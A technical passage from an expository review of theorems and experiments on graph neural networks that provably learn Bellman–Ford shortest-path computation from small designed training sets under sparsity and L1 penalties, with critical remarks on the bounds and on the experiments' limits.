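Nerem and colleagues proved two theorems of this kind. The first applies to a network with five parameters, which is too small to need a sparsity penalty. The second covers networks of any width and depth, and its proof depends heavily on the penalty.

### Five parameters and eight graphs

The small network carries out one round of Bellman–Ford. If its parameters are $p$, $q$, $r$, $b$ and $c$, the update is

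$$d_v^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big(r\,\min_{u}\, \sigma(p\,d_u + q\,w_{uv} + b) + c\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The minimum is over $v$ and its neighbours, and $v$ has a self-loop of weight 0. With $p = q = r = 1$ and no biases, this is exactly the Bellman–Ford update. It is also exact with $p = q = \tfrac12$ and $r = 2$, because only the products $rp$ and $rq$ matter. The training set must therefore force both products to be 1 and the combined bias $rb + c$ to be 0.

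Four of the eight training graphs have a single edge, of weight 2, 4, 6 or 8. They start at round 0, when the far node holds $\beta$, the large number that represents infinity. After one round, the far node should hold the edge's weight. The other four graphs have two edges, the first of weight 10, 12, 14 or 16 and the second of weight 0. They start after round 1, when the middle node already has the right distance. The last node should then copy that distance.

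Each kind of graph isolates one of the products. On a single edge of weight $a$, the source's distance is 0, so $p$ has no effect on its message. If the minimum selects that message and neither ReLU cuts it off, the far node's output is

$$rq\,a + (rb + c)$$

This is a straight line in $a$, and the right answer is $a$, so two correct points force the slope $rq$ to be 1 and the intercept $rb + c$ to be 0. On the two-edge graphs, the last edge has weight 0, so $q$ has no effect, and the same argument gives $rp = 1$.

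Small errors in the outputs cause only small errors in the slope and intercept. Suppose every output is within $\delta$ of the right answer. The weights of any two single-edge graphs differ by at least 2, so the slope is off by at most $2\delta/2 = \delta$. The smaller of the two weights is at most 6, so the intercept is off by at most $\delta + 6\delta = 7\delta$.

### Why two graphs of each kind are not enough

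The output can leave that line because the network has flat regions, where the output doesn't change with $a$. If $qa + b$ is negative, the inner ReLU returns 0 and the output is $\sigma(c)$. If the far node's message to itself is the smaller one, the output depends on $\beta$ but not on $a$. Each of these two regions can give the right answer for at most one weight, and so for at most one of the four graphs, which leaves at least two on the line. The input to the outer ReLU can't be negative for any of the four, because the output would then be 0.

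With three graphs the argument fails. Take weights 2, 4 and 6, and let $r = 1$, $q = 2$, $b = -6$, $c = 2$ and $p = 10/\beta$. The far node's output is then

$$2 + \min\big(4,\ \sigma(2a - 6)\big)$$

This gives 2, 4 and 6, which are all correct even though $rq$ is 2. It gives 2 for an edge of weight 3 and 6 for an edge of weight 5. For a fourth graph of weight 8, the output is still 6, which shows the error.

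This network also gives the source a distance of 2 instead of 0, so checking the source's output helps too. That check rules out a remaining case in which $b$ is negative, $c$ is positive and $rb + c$ is 0. The source's message to itself would then be 0, and its output would be $c$ instead of 0.

A negative $r$ is also impossible. Both $p$ and $q$ would have to be negative to keep the products near 1. Larger distances would then give smaller messages, so the far node would always select its own message, which contains $\beta$, and its output would be the same on all four single-edge graphs.

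The theorem combines these steps. For any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, if the network's output at every node in the eight graphs is within $\varepsilon/20$ of the correct value, then after one round on any graph, its output at a node with correct value $x$ is between $(1-\varepsilon)x - \varepsilon$ and $(1+\varepsilon)x + \varepsilon$. For example, if the training errors are below 0.005, the output for a correct distance of 50 is between 44.9 and 55.1. The bound holds for any number of nodes because the network applies the same five parameters at every node.

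Nerem and colleagues also trained this network by gradient descent without any penalty. Its parameters converged to the predicted values, and its average relative error on larger test graphs fell to 0.0018.

### What a wider network can hide

A wider network has many such units side by side and adds up their outputs. This gives it room for errors that the eight graphs cannot reveal. Suppose the first unit computes the right answer and the second adds

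$$\min_u\, \sigma(d_u + w_{uv} - 16)$$

No correct answer in the training set is larger than 16, so the second unit always returns 0 there and the training error is exactly zero. But at a distance of 20, the second unit adds 4 and the network returns 24. Adding a graph with a longer distance would reveal this unit's error, but another unit could start at a higher threshold.

The second unit is not free, however. The first unit needs three non-zero parameters, and the second adds four more, including its bias. A loss that charges for each non-zero parameter would therefore favour the network without the second unit. Nerem and colleagues use

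$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \text{mean absolute error} + \eta\,\|\theta\|_0$$

where $\|\theta\|_0$ is the number of non-zero parameters, usually called the L0 norm, and $\eta$ is the price of each one. The mean runs over all nodes in the training graphs that the source can reach.

### The training set for two rounds

The main theorem is about networks that learn $K$ rounds of Bellman–Ford at once. For $K = 2$, the training set has 18 graphs. A path written as $(a, 5, 0)$ starts at the source and has three edges with those weights.

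| Training graphs | Number | Starts after | Right answer at the last node | What they force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edge of weight 1 | 1 | Round 0 | 1 | Every layer passes on some information |
| Path (1, 0) | 1 | Round 1 | 1 | Distances have a positive effect |
| Ladder (described below) | 1 | Round 0 | 0 on one side, 1 on the other | Two layers combine distances with edge weights |
| Paths (a, 0, 0), a = 0 to 4 | 5 | Round 1 | a | Existing distances keep their scale |
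| Paths (a, 5, 0), a = 0 to 4 | 5 | Round 1 | a + 5 | The first round adds edge weights at the right scale |
| Paths (a, 0, 5), a = 0 to 4 | 5 | Round 1 | a + 5 | The second round does too |

For general $K$, the paths have $K+1$ edges, $a$ runs from 0 to $2K$, and the other non-zero weight, $2K+1$, appears in turn on each edge after the first. The formal definition in the 2025 version omits the paths with this weight on the second edge, apparently by mistake, since the proof uses them.

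The ladder is the only one of the 18 graphs that isn't a path. It has two rows of three nodes, $v_0, v_1, v_2$ and $u_0, u_1, u_2$, with $v_0$ as the source. Edges along a row have weight 0. Diagonal edges, such as $v_0$–$u_1$ and $u_0$–$v_1$, connect each node to the next position in the other row and have weight 1. A route that stays in the source's row has total weight 0, and the shortest route to any node in the other row has total weight 1.

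| Round | $v_0$ | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | $u_0$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | β | β | β | β | β |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | β | β | 1 | β |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The nodes $v_1$ and $u_1$ have the same four neighbours, so a layer that ignores edge weights gives them the same output. Each also has two edges of weight 0 and two of weight 1, so a layer that ignores the neighbours' distances also gives them the same output. Only a layer that uses both edge weights and distances can separate $v_1$ from $u_1$. Once these nodes differ, a second such layer can separate $v_2$ from $u_2$. In the same way, a network needs at least $K$ such layers to get the ladder for $K$ rounds right.

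### Counting the parameters

In the full network, the functions $f_{\text{agg}}$ and $f_{\text{up}}$ in each layer are multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of simple layers with a ReLU after each one. Let each perceptron have $m$ layers and let the graph network have $L$ layers, where $L$ is at least $K$. The smallest number of non-zero parameters that can do the job is

$$S = mL + mK + K$$

The first term comes from the single-edge graph. If the weights in any layer of some $f_{\text{up}}$ were all zero, its output would be the same for both nodes of that graph. Every later layer would then compute equal values for the two nodes, so their final outputs would be equal, but the correct outputs are 0 and 1. Each of the $L$ update perceptrons therefore needs at least one non-zero weight in each of its $m$ layers.

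The remaining weights come from the ladder, which requires $K$ aggregation perceptrons that respond to their input. These need at least $mK$ weights, plus one extra first-layer weight each, because each perceptron must take in both a distance and an edge weight. For a two-layer network with two-layer perceptrons and two rounds, the total is $4 + 4 + 2 = 10$.

Bellman–Ford needs only $S$ nonzero weights, and Nerem and colleagues give an explicit construction in which each of them is one. If the network has more than $K$ layers, the extra layers pass distances on unchanged. This construction has zero training error, so its loss is $\eta S$.

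To show that no network can do better, they choose a small value of $\eta$. If the training set has $M$ reachable nodes in total, then

$$\eta < \frac{1}{2MS}$$

If a network gives the same output for two nodes whose correct outputs differ by 1, its total error on them is at least 1, so its mean error is at least $1/M$. The penalty for all $S$ necessary parameters is less than half of that, so leaving one out always raises the loss. Each unnecessary parameter adds $\eta$ to the loss and can't reduce the error, which is already zero without it. A network whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, with $\varepsilon < \eta$, must therefore have exactly $S$ non-zero parameters. All its biases are zero.

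The condition counts weights regardless of their size, so one surplus weight of 0.000001 puts the network outside the theorem, just as a surplus weight of 10 would.

### Fixing the values

With so few non-zero parameters, each node has only one number to pass on. The whole network, however wide, reduces to $K$ updates of the form

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mu_k \min_u\left(h_u^{(k-1)} + \nu_k\, w_{uv}\right)$$

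The numbers $\mu_k$ and $\nu_k$ are positive products and ratios of the remaining weights. The single-edge graph rules out a negative effect of edge weights, because the last node would then output 0 instead of 1. The path (1, 0) rules out a zero or negative effect of distances for the same reason.

For $K = 2$, consider a path with edge weights $a$, $s$ and $t$ that starts after round 1. If each node takes the message from the node before it, the last node's output is

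$$\mu_1\mu_2\,a + \mu_1\mu_2\nu_1\,s + \mu_2\nu_2\,t$$

The right answer is $a + s + t$. Changing $a$ shows whether $\mu_1\mu_2$ is 1, changing $s$ from 0 to 5 shows whether the second product is 1, and changing $t$ shows whether the third is.

These products do not determine every parameter. A network with $\mu_1 = 2$, $\nu_1 = 1$, $\mu_2 = \tfrac12$ and $\nu_2 = 2$ also satisfies all three conditions. On the four-node graph from the first section, its first layer gives 4 for A and 12 for B, twice the correct values. Its second layer then gives B the correct value, $\tfrac12\min(12,\ 4 + 2 \cdot 1) = 3$. The network has learned Bellman–Ford but scales its intermediate distances, so comparing them directly with the true distances would wrongly suggest an error.

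The five values of $a$ serve the same purpose as the four single-edge graphs in the small network. A node on the path might take its own message, or one from the node after it, and then the final output would not depend on $a$. For a given $t$, each of the two layers can cause this for at most one of the five values, because two paths with different right answers cannot have the same output. At least three values are therefore unaffected when $t = 0$, and at least three when $t = 5$, so at least one is unaffected in both cases. Comparing the two paths with that value of $a$ isolates the effect of $t$.

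### From 18 graphs to any graph

All the factors are positive, so we can move them inside the minimum. The network's output at a node is therefore the smallest weighted length among all routes of at most $K$ edges. If every product is between $1 - \delta$ and $1 + \delta$, then every route's computed length is within a factor of $1 \pm \delta$ of its true length, and the smallest computed length is within the same factor of the smallest true length. This argument does not depend on the number of nodes or how they are connected.

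It remains to find $\delta$. A network within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum loss has a mean training error of at most $\varepsilon$, so its total error over all $M$ nodes is at most $M\varepsilon$. In the worst case, all of that error is at a single node. The theorem accordingly states that on any graph whose weights add up to less than $\beta$,

$$(1 - M\varepsilon)\,x_v \ \le\ h_v \ \le\ (1 + M\varepsilon)\,x_v$$

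where $x_v$ is the right value after $K$ rounds. The proof in the 2025 version actually ends with $2M\varepsilon$, because it compares two paths that can each be off by $M\varepsilon$. For two or more rounds, a small change recovers the stated bound. With $K = 2$, at least three of the five values of $a$ are usable, so two of them differ by at least 2. Dividing by that difference halves the error in $\mu_1\mu_2$. The other products are closer still to 1, because there the weights differ by 5.

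The 18 graphs have 71 reachable nodes. With $S = 10$, $\eta$ must be below 1/1,420, or about 0.0007. Since $\varepsilon$ must be smaller than $\eta$, the relative error $M\varepsilon$ is below 5% for every network that meets the condition. Checking such a network on these 18 small graphs gives a guarantee for all larger ones, which an ordinary test set of any size can't provide.

A designer can add other training graphs, but this weakens the bound. The loss is a mean, so each added node makes an error at one of the original 71 nodes count for less. Adding 1,000 random 16-node graphs, for example, raises $M$ from 71 to 16,071. The same excess loss $\varepsilon$ could then include an error 226 times as large on a critical path, and the largest allowed $\eta$ shrinks by the same factor. This is a worst-case result and doesn't mean that extra graphs make training worse. A designer could keep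 the bound from weakening by giving the original graphs more weight in the loss.

The guarantee covers only $K$ rounds. A two-round network can process a path of 1,001 nodes, but a single pass gives correct distances only for nodes within two edges of the source. In the abstract of the 2025 version, Nerem and colleagues wrote that the networks are guaranteed to extrapolate to arbitrary shortest-path problems of any size. In the abstract of the 2026 version, in the proceedings of the Conference on Learning Theory, they claim only that the network implements $K$ steps of Bellman–Ford and computes $K$-step distances, which is closer to the theorem.

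*MINAR*, which analyses the circuits inside networks of this kind, cites the theorem as proof that a properly designed network will learn a specific algorithm. But the theorem describes networks whose loss is already near the minimum, and doesn't prove that gradient descent will find such a network.

### Training with an L1 penalty

Gradient descent can't minimise the number of non-zero parameters directly. The count jumps by one when a weight leaves zero and is constant everywhere else, so its gradient is zero wherever it is defined. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues replaced the count with an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of all parameters.

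An L1 penalty also favours solutions with few active units. If $n$ units share one Bellman–Ford round equally, each with $rp = rq = 1/n$, the smallest possible sum of absolute weights is $2\sqrt{2n}$, which is 2.8 for one unit and 22.6 for 64. But L1 is not equivalent to penalising the count, because it also shrinks weights that the algorithm needs, and the theorem applies only to the count. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) later proved a guarantee with a differentiable penalty and a smaller training set.

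The main experiment used a two-layer network with 64 hidden units in its aggregation and update functions. It learned two rounds of Bellman–Ford from the designed set plus eight more paths, four with three nodes and four with five. The theorem does not require the extra paths, but Nerem and colleagues found that they made training converge more easily. Adding them raises $M$ from 71 to 103, which weakens the bound by about 45%.

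The 200 test graphs were cycles of three or four nodes, complete graphs with up to 200 nodes, and Erdős–Rényi graphs with an edge probability of one half. The researchers trained each network twice on the same graphs, once with the L1 penalty and once without. The five-parameter network is included for comparison.

| Network | Rounds learned | Test error with penalty | Test error without penalty |
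|---|---|---|---|
| Five parameters | 1 | – | 0.0018 |
| One layer, 64 units | 1 | 0.00008 | 0.212 |
| Two layers | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0312 |
| Two layers | 2 | 0.006 | 0.288 |

The error is the average of $|1 - x/h|$, where $x$ is the correct distance and $h$ is the network's output. An error of 0.288 at a node means the output is either 40% too large or 22% too small.

The designed set alone was not enough to make the networks learn the algorithm in this experiment. The one-layer networks are the clearest example. Both reached a mean squared training error of 0.002, but their test errors differed by a factor of more than 2,000, so training error gave no indication of which network had learned the algorithm. The penalised network learned it with roughly the three non-zero weights that the theory predicts, out of 258 parameters. In the penalised two-layer network, the first layer multiplied both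 distances and edge weights by some number, and the second layer undid the scaling, much as in the example with $\mu_1 = 2$. The unpenalised networks did not converge to a solution this sparse. Nerem and colleagues do not identify which of the extra weights caused the errors.

They also report that the regularised loss of their larger penalised networks fell within the range that the theorem requires. The evidence therefore supports both parts of the argument, since gradient descent with L1 found solutions of the right form and those solutions worked on much larger graphs. They give only one figure per configuration, with no spread over random starting weights. That is a weakness, given how much chance affected the Neural GPU, but chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps as large as those in the table.

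### Larger graphs and repeated passes

A second test used sparse Erdős–Rényi graphs with an average of five neighbours per node. Nerem and colleagues applied the two-round network once to compute two rounds, and three times in a row to compute six.

| Nodes | With penalty, one pass | With penalty, three passes | No penalty, one pass | No penalty, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.0022 | 0.0202 | 0.0617 |
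| 500 | 0.0036 | 0.0029 | 0.0242 | 0.0881 |
| 1,000 | 0.0035 | 0.0041 | 0.0183 | 0.0951 |

For a single pass, graph size makes almost no difference to either network. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the test error includes every node. In a graph with 1,000 nodes and five neighbours per node, only about 31 nodes are within two edges of the source. For the other 97% or so, the error measures only whether the network leaves $\beta$ unchanged.

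Three passes are a better test, because six edges are enough to reach nearly every node. The unpenalised network's error is three to five times as large as after one pass, while the penalised network's error stays at 0.4% or less. The unpenalised network's error is therefore 23 to 30 times the penalised network's, up from about 6 times after one pass.

Three passes are few compared with the 500 that a path with 1,000 edges would need. If each of those 500 passes made every distance 0.4% too long, the final answer would be more than three times the correct one. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it bounds only the error of each pass, and those errors multiply over repeated passes. The experiments include no test on long paths, so they don't show whether the network's actual errors would accumulate this way or cancel out.

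The benefit of the penalty also depends on the architecture. In the main experiment, the first layer passed eight numbers per node to the second. When the researchers reduced this to one, the error at 1,000 nodes was 0.0180 with the penalty and 0.0308 without it. After three passes, it was 0.0199 with the penalty and 0.0367 without it. The penalised network was better in every comparison they report, but here by less than a factor of two. The penalty probably helps less in this case because a narrower connection between layers leaves less room for surplus computations. The five-parameter network, which also had little room for them, needed no penalty.

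### The missing comparison with random graphs

These experiments vary the penalty but keep the training graphs the same. Measuring the value of the designed set would also require training the same networks on random graphs, with and without the penalty. The 2025 version has no such control, and the abstract of the proceedings version doesn't mention one.

The theorem proves that the designed graphs are sufficient when combined with the penalty, but not that they are necessary. A penalised network might learn the same few parameters from ordinary random graphs, which also contain edges of different weights and routes of two edges. If so, the low test errors would be due mainly to min aggregation and the penalty, and the main advantage of the designed set would be the theorem's guarantee.

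## Smaller training sets and guarantees for other algorithms

The theorem of Nerem and colleagues covers only one algorithm, and gradient descent can't directly minimise the penalty it relies on. Wittig and colleagues, who include Nerem, work on both problems. They give a general argument for when a finite training set is enough to learn an algorithm on graphs of every size. For two rounds of Bellman–Ford, they cut the training set from 18 graphs to three.

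### Covering the inputs with training points

The general argument relies on the right answer and the network's output both changing gradually as the input changes, not on the algorithm's individual steps. A network that is right at one input then can't be far wrong at a nearby one, so it is enough to have a training point near every possible input.

Take a target function on the interval from 0 to 10 whose slope is never steeper than 2, and suppose the same is true of the network. The designer wants an error of at most 0.1 everywhere. Training points spaced 0.04 apart put every input within 0.02 of one of them, which takes 250 points. If $f$ is the network, $f^*$ the target and $x_i$ the training point nearest to $x$, the triangle inequality gives

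$$|f(x) - f^*(x)| \le |f(x) - f(x_i)| + |f(x_i) - f^*(x_i)| + |f^*(x_i) - f^*(x)|$$

The first and last terms are each at most 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. That leaves 0.02 for the middle term, the error at the training point.

As with the earlier theorem, though, the average loss can be low even when the error at one point is large. An error of 0.1 at one of the 250 points and none at the others gives a mean of only 0.0004. To rule out an error above 0.02 at any point, the mean must be at most 0.02/250, or 0.00008. The constants in the theorem are stricter still, partly because they allow the network to be slightly steeper than the target. For this example, they require 900 points and a loss below about 0.00004.

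The limit on the slope is essential. A network whose slope could reach 100 might be exactly right at all 250 points and wrong by about 2 halfway between them. Wittig and colleagues therefore add a penalty for steepness. The true maximum slope of a network is hard to compute, so they penalise an upper bound on it, which for a plain ReLU network is the product of one norm per layer:

$$\text{penalty} = \eta\,\text{ReLU}(B_{\text{network}} - B_{\text{target}})$$

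The penalty is zero until the network's bound exceeds the target's. The network's bound can be much larger than its real slope. For example, a network that computes ReLU($x$) twice and subtracts one copy from the other always outputs 0, so its slope is 0, but its bound is $\sqrt2 \cdot \sqrt2 = 2$. The theorem therefore assumes that networks with a low enough bound, not just a low enough slope, can approximate the target as closely as the designer likes.

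### From numbers to graphs

To apply this to graphs, Wittig and colleagues need a distance between inputs, where an input is a graph together with one of its nodes. They base it on the information that can reach the node through the network's layers. With min aggregation, a thousand neighbours with the same state and edge weight have the same effect as one. Two neighbourhoods therefore count as close if every member of each has a close match in the other, even if the neighbourhoods differ in size.

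A node in a million-node graph can thus be close to a node in a small graph, and a finite training set can cover graphs of every size, but only if the features and edge weights stay within a fixed range.

The training set may still be too large to build. Suppose that neighbours' states and edge weights both lie between 0 and 1, and that the designer wants to match each to within 0.05. This divides the possible neighbours into 100 cells. A neighbourhood can occupy any non-empty combination of cells, so there are $2^{100} - 1$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$, for a single layer. Wittig and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem only shows that a suitable training set exists, and that finding one may take a lot of computation. The theorem is useful for identifying which algorithms the argument covers, but it doesn't specify which graphs to build.

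### Algorithms that fit

The argument applies to distances computed by a fixed number of Bellman–Ford rounds. If every starting value and edge weight changes by at most $\delta$, the right answer after $K$ rounds changes by at most $(K+1)\delta$, because a route contains one starting value and at most $K$ edges. The argument doesn't apply to predecessors. At a near-tie, a tiny change in one weight can switch the right predecessor, so no function with a bounded slope can always give the right one.

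Dynamic programmes with a fixed number of stages also fit, because many of them are shortest-path problems on another graph. The knapsack problem is to choose items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 5 and three items have weights 2, 3 and 4 and values 3, 4 and 5. The best choice is the first two items, with a total value of 7.

In the corresponding graph, node $(i, j)$ represents having considered the first $i$ items and chosen some with total weight $j$. Skipping the next item corresponds to an edge of length 0 to $(i+1, j)$. Taking it corresponds to an edge to $(i+1, j + \text{item weight})$ whose length is minus the item's value. The shortest path through all three stages has length −7.

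Raising the weight limit from 5 to 1,000 enlarges this graph from 24 nodes to 4,004, but the network needs no more layers because a route still passes through three items. Each additional item requires another layer, so the guarantee extends to larger weight limits but not to more items. Wittig and colleagues say the same reasoning applies to other dynamic programmes, such as computing the edit distance between two strings.

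Their example for mean aggregation is PageRank, which rates each node by the ratings of its neighbours. They use the update

$$r_u^{\text{new}} = (1-\xi) + \xi \cdot (\text{weighted average of the neighbours' ratings})$$

with $\xi$ between 0 and 1. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\xi$, so the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the graph. If $\xi$ is 0.85 and no rating starts more than 1 away from its final value, 29 rounds bring the error below 0.01.

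This example is weaker than it looks because all ratings start at 1 and the formula averages them, so every node in every graph keeps a rating of 1. A network could get that right by always outputting 1. Ordinary PageRank divides each neighbour's rating by that neighbour's number of links and adds the results. If ratings average 1, a hub's rating then grows without limit as it gains neighbours that have no other links, and the covering argument doesn't cover this case.

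### Where the argument stops

Counting neighbours is the simplest case where the argument fails. A network that sums its messages rather than averaging them can count a node's neighbours exactly. But if its output may change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, nodes with 10, 20, 30 and so on neighbours must all lie at least $10/L$ apart. There are infinitely many such nodes, so no finite training set has a point near every one. Limiting the number of neighbours removes this obstacle.

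That is a gap in the proof method, not evidence that networks can't learn to count. A network that multiplies the number of neighbours by a single adjustable weight can learn that weight from one example and then count correctly on any graph. Wittig and colleagues say only that such functions are "(possibly) not learnable".

In other failures, no choice of network weights gives the right answer. One of their examples has six nodes in two triangles. In the first triangle, A–B has weight 3, and A–C and B–C have weight 1. In the second, E–F has weight 3, and D–E and D–F have weight 1. An edge C–D of weight 5 joins them. If A is the source, B is at distance 2 and E is at distance 7. Unless A is marked as the source, a message-passing network must give B and E the same output, because their surroundings are identical at every depth. Bellman–Ford's starting values normally mark the source, because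 only it starts at 0.

Minimum spanning trees, which connect all nodes at the lowest total weight, cause a similar problem for whole graphs. The tree for the two triangles has a total weight of 9, since it must include C–D, the edge of weight 5. Wittig and colleagues rearrange the other six edges into a ring, A–B–D–F–E–C–A, with weights 3, 1, 1, 3, 1 and 1, and keep C–D as a chord. The tree's total weight falls to 7 because it no longer needs the chord. Every node still has the same kinds of edges and neighbours, so a standard message-passing network gives both graphs the same output.

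Marking one node doesn't always solve this. The same researchers construct two 14-node graphs with tree costs of 39 and 31 that remain indistinguishable even with a suitably chosen node marked in each. They prove that a more expressive network, which marks every node in turn and combines the results, can approximate the cost for graphs with a fixed number of nodes, but this doesn't guarantee anything for larger graphs.

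### One training path for each number

For Bellman–Ford, Wittig and colleagues replace the vast cover with a training set they can write down. A route of $K$ edges contains $K+1$ numbers (the starting value of its first node and its $K$ edge weights). The training set has one path graph for each of these numbers, in which that number is a large value $c$ and the others are 0.

For two rounds, the training set consists of three paths, each with nodes A, B and C. B and C start at $\beta$, as before.

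| Path | Starting value of A | Weight of A–B | Weight of B–C | Right answer at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $c$ | 0 | 0 | $c$ |
| 2 | 0 | $c$ | 0 | $c$ |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | $c$ | $c$ |

The loss depends only on the output at C. If the network multiplies the three numbers by factors $\gamma_0$, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ and adds the results, its outputs on the three paths are $\gamma_0 c$, $\gamma_1 c$ and $\gamma_2 c$. Each path therefore checks only one factor, because the numbers multiplied by the other two are 0.

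The right answer is $c$ for all three paths, though, so a network that ignores its input and always outputs $c$ has zero training error. Because the training set can't rule out this shortcut, the penalty has to do so.

The penalty is a weighted L1 norm. Its coefficient is 1 for biases and for the weights that read in edge weights, and larger for the weights in later layers, which affect more of the path's numbers. With two-layer perceptrons and $K = 2$, an exact Bellman–Ford network in which every necessary weight is 1 has a penalty of $20\eta$. A network that produces a constant 50, by starting from a bias of 7.7 in the last aggregation function and multiplying it by 2.55 twice, has a penalty of about $23\eta$, which is only slightly more. For $c$ near $10^{11}$, the smallest penalty for a constant network of this form is about $400\eta$, far more than for the exact network. A large $c$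 also means that any shortfall in the three factors produces a large error, because a factor of 0.99 produces an error of $0.01c$.

If the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, with $\varepsilon \le \tfrac12$, the theorem guarantees for every node of every graph with non-negative weights that

$$|h_v - x_v| \le \varepsilon\,(x_v + 1)$$

Here $h_v$ is the network's output and $x_v$ is the correct value after $K$ rounds. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, the output for a distance of 50 is off by at most 0.51. Unlike the covering argument, this guarantee sets no upper limit on the weights.

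Knapsack graphs have negative weights, but a designer can remove them by adding the highest item value to every edge. Every complete route has exactly one edge per item, so this lengthens them all by the same amount and doesn't change which one is best.

### What the guarantee costs

The theorem holds only if the penalty and the training weight are both large enough. With $m$ layers in each perceptron and $N$ training nodes, it requires

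$$\eta \ge 2K\,e^{m(K^2+3K)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad c \ge 4mKN\eta$$

For two-layer perceptrons and the smallest training set, the minimum values are as follows.

| Rounds | Penalty $\eta$ | Training weight $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 1.9 × 10⁹ | 9.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 3 | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ |

This growth is faster than exponential in $K$, since the exponent contains $K^2$. Wittig and colleagues describe it as exponential and concede that it may be prohibitive. The exponential factor comes from the biases, because later layers can multiply a small bias many times over and the proof must cover the worst case.

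Ordinary computer arithmetic also can't represent such large numbers precisely enough. For two rounds, the minimum loss is about 4 × 10¹⁰, and a network has to come within 0.5 of it. In 32-bit arithmetic, which is common in training, representable numbers of that size are 4,096 apart. For three rounds, the minimum is about 9 × 10¹⁷, and representable numbers are 128 apart even in 64-bit arithmetic. Computing the loss at these precisions would therefore not show whether a network met the condition.

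The architecture is also more restricted than in the earlier theorem. The network must have exactly $K$ layers, and each message that enters a minimum must be a single number. Neither theorem proves that gradient descent reaches the required loss.

In return, the L1 penalty has a usable gradient, and the training set grows by only one path per round. A designer can add other graphs to the training set without losing the guarantee, but $c$ has to grow in proportion to the number of training nodes.

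### Ways around the large numbers

An appendix to the same work gives several remedies. The simplest is to remove all biases from the network. If every starting value and weight doubles, the output of a ReLU network without biases doubles too, as Bellman–Ford's does. Such a network can't produce a constant output, and the exponential requirement on $\eta$ disappears. With $\eta = 0.1$ and the three paths for two rounds, $c$ only has to be at least 4.8. The error bound becomes $\varepsilon C x_v$, where the theorem doesn't specify the constant $C$.

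A designer who wants to keep the biases can include every path twice, once with $c$ and once with $2c$, so that a constant output can't be right for both. The single-edge graphs constrained the five-parameter network in the same way. The researchers only sketch this proof.

They have no proof for messages of more than one number, where the minimum can combine parts of different routes. Suppose each message in the last layer consists of two numbers, $0.9h + 0.1w$ and $0.1h + 0.9w$, where $h$ is the neighbour's distance and $w$ is the edge weight. Their sum is the correct offer, $h + w$. The network takes the minimum of each number separately and adds the two minima. If the first layer is exact, $c = 50$ and $\beta = 1{,}000$, this network gets all three training paths right.

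Now let two tied routes reach the same node.

| Message from | $h$ | $w$ | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour 1 | 50 | 0 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Neighbour 2 | 0 | 50 | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Minimum of each | – | – | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The right answer is 50, but the network returns 10, which isn't the length of either route. Paths can't expose this error because a path has only one route from the source.

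Wittig and colleagues propose an "edge case graph" for this purpose. For two rounds, the graph consists of the three training paths joined at both ends, so three routes of total weight $c$ lead to the last node, each with its weight in a different position. They conjecture that adding this graph to the training set would restore the guarantee for wider messages, and that a standard L1 penalty would then work as well as the weighted one.

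### What happened in training

The experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions. Wittig and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 64 hidden units on two rounds of Bellman–Ford, with $c = 50$ and $\eta = 0.1$. That penalty is about 20 billion times weaker than the theorem requires. The first layer's messages contained 16 numbers instead of one.

To make training easier, they also added copies of the paths with the weights multiplied by 0.5 and 2, and a path graph with several routes to its farthest node. These additions are close to the remedies in the appendix. In particular, the right answers are now 25, 50 and 100, so a constant output no longer fits.

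The test graphs had between 64 and 1,024 nodes and weights drawn uniformly between 1 and 100. The score is the average of $|h_v - x_v|/(x_v + 1)$ over all nodes, so lower is better. Each figure is the mean of three training runs.

| Test graphs | 64 nodes | 256 nodes | 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi, 6.4 neighbours on average | 0.0035 | 0.0033 | 0.0030 |
| Erdős–Rényi, edge probability 0.1 | 0.0034 | 0.0037 | 0.0038 |
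| Mixed, including complete, star and path graphs | 0.0032 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |

A score of 0.0033 means an error of about 0.33 on a distance of 100. The second row is the most informative about size. The first has the same weakness as the earlier test on sparse graphs, since two rounds reach only about 5% of a 1,024-node graph. In the second, the edge probability is 0.1, so nearly every node in a graph of that size is within two edges, and the low score reflects real distances. The scores were about 0.008 on Cora and Citeseer, two networks of scientific citations.

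As expected, the trained network's biases converged to zero, and most weight matrices of the update functions kept a single non-zero entry. The final training loss was 2.05, close to the loss of 2.0 for an exact Bellman–Ford network under this penalty. Gradient descent evidently found a solution of the expected form under conditions far milder than the theorem's, which suggests that the enormous constants come from the proof.

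When the researchers removed the source's mark from the data, the network failed even on the training set, with a loss of 28.5. Its test scores were between 0.82 and 0.99, while a network that answered 0 everywhere would score close to 1.

To test the penalty, they trained the same architecture with three versions of it and used the mixed test graphs.

| Penalty | Range of mean scores, 64 to 1,024 nodes |
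|---|---|
| Weighted L1 | 0.0032–0.0033 |
| Standard L1 | 0.0053–0.0061 |
| L2 (based on squared weights) | 0.0133–0.0369 |

The weighted penalty was best at every size, but standard L1 also generalised well, and the difference between errors of 0.3% and 0.6% matters little for most purposes. The L2 results varied so much that the standard deviation was usually larger than the mean. With three runs, that could mean two good runs and one bad one. The comparison doesn't include a network without a penalty, so it can't confirm the large benefit that Nerem and colleagues measured.

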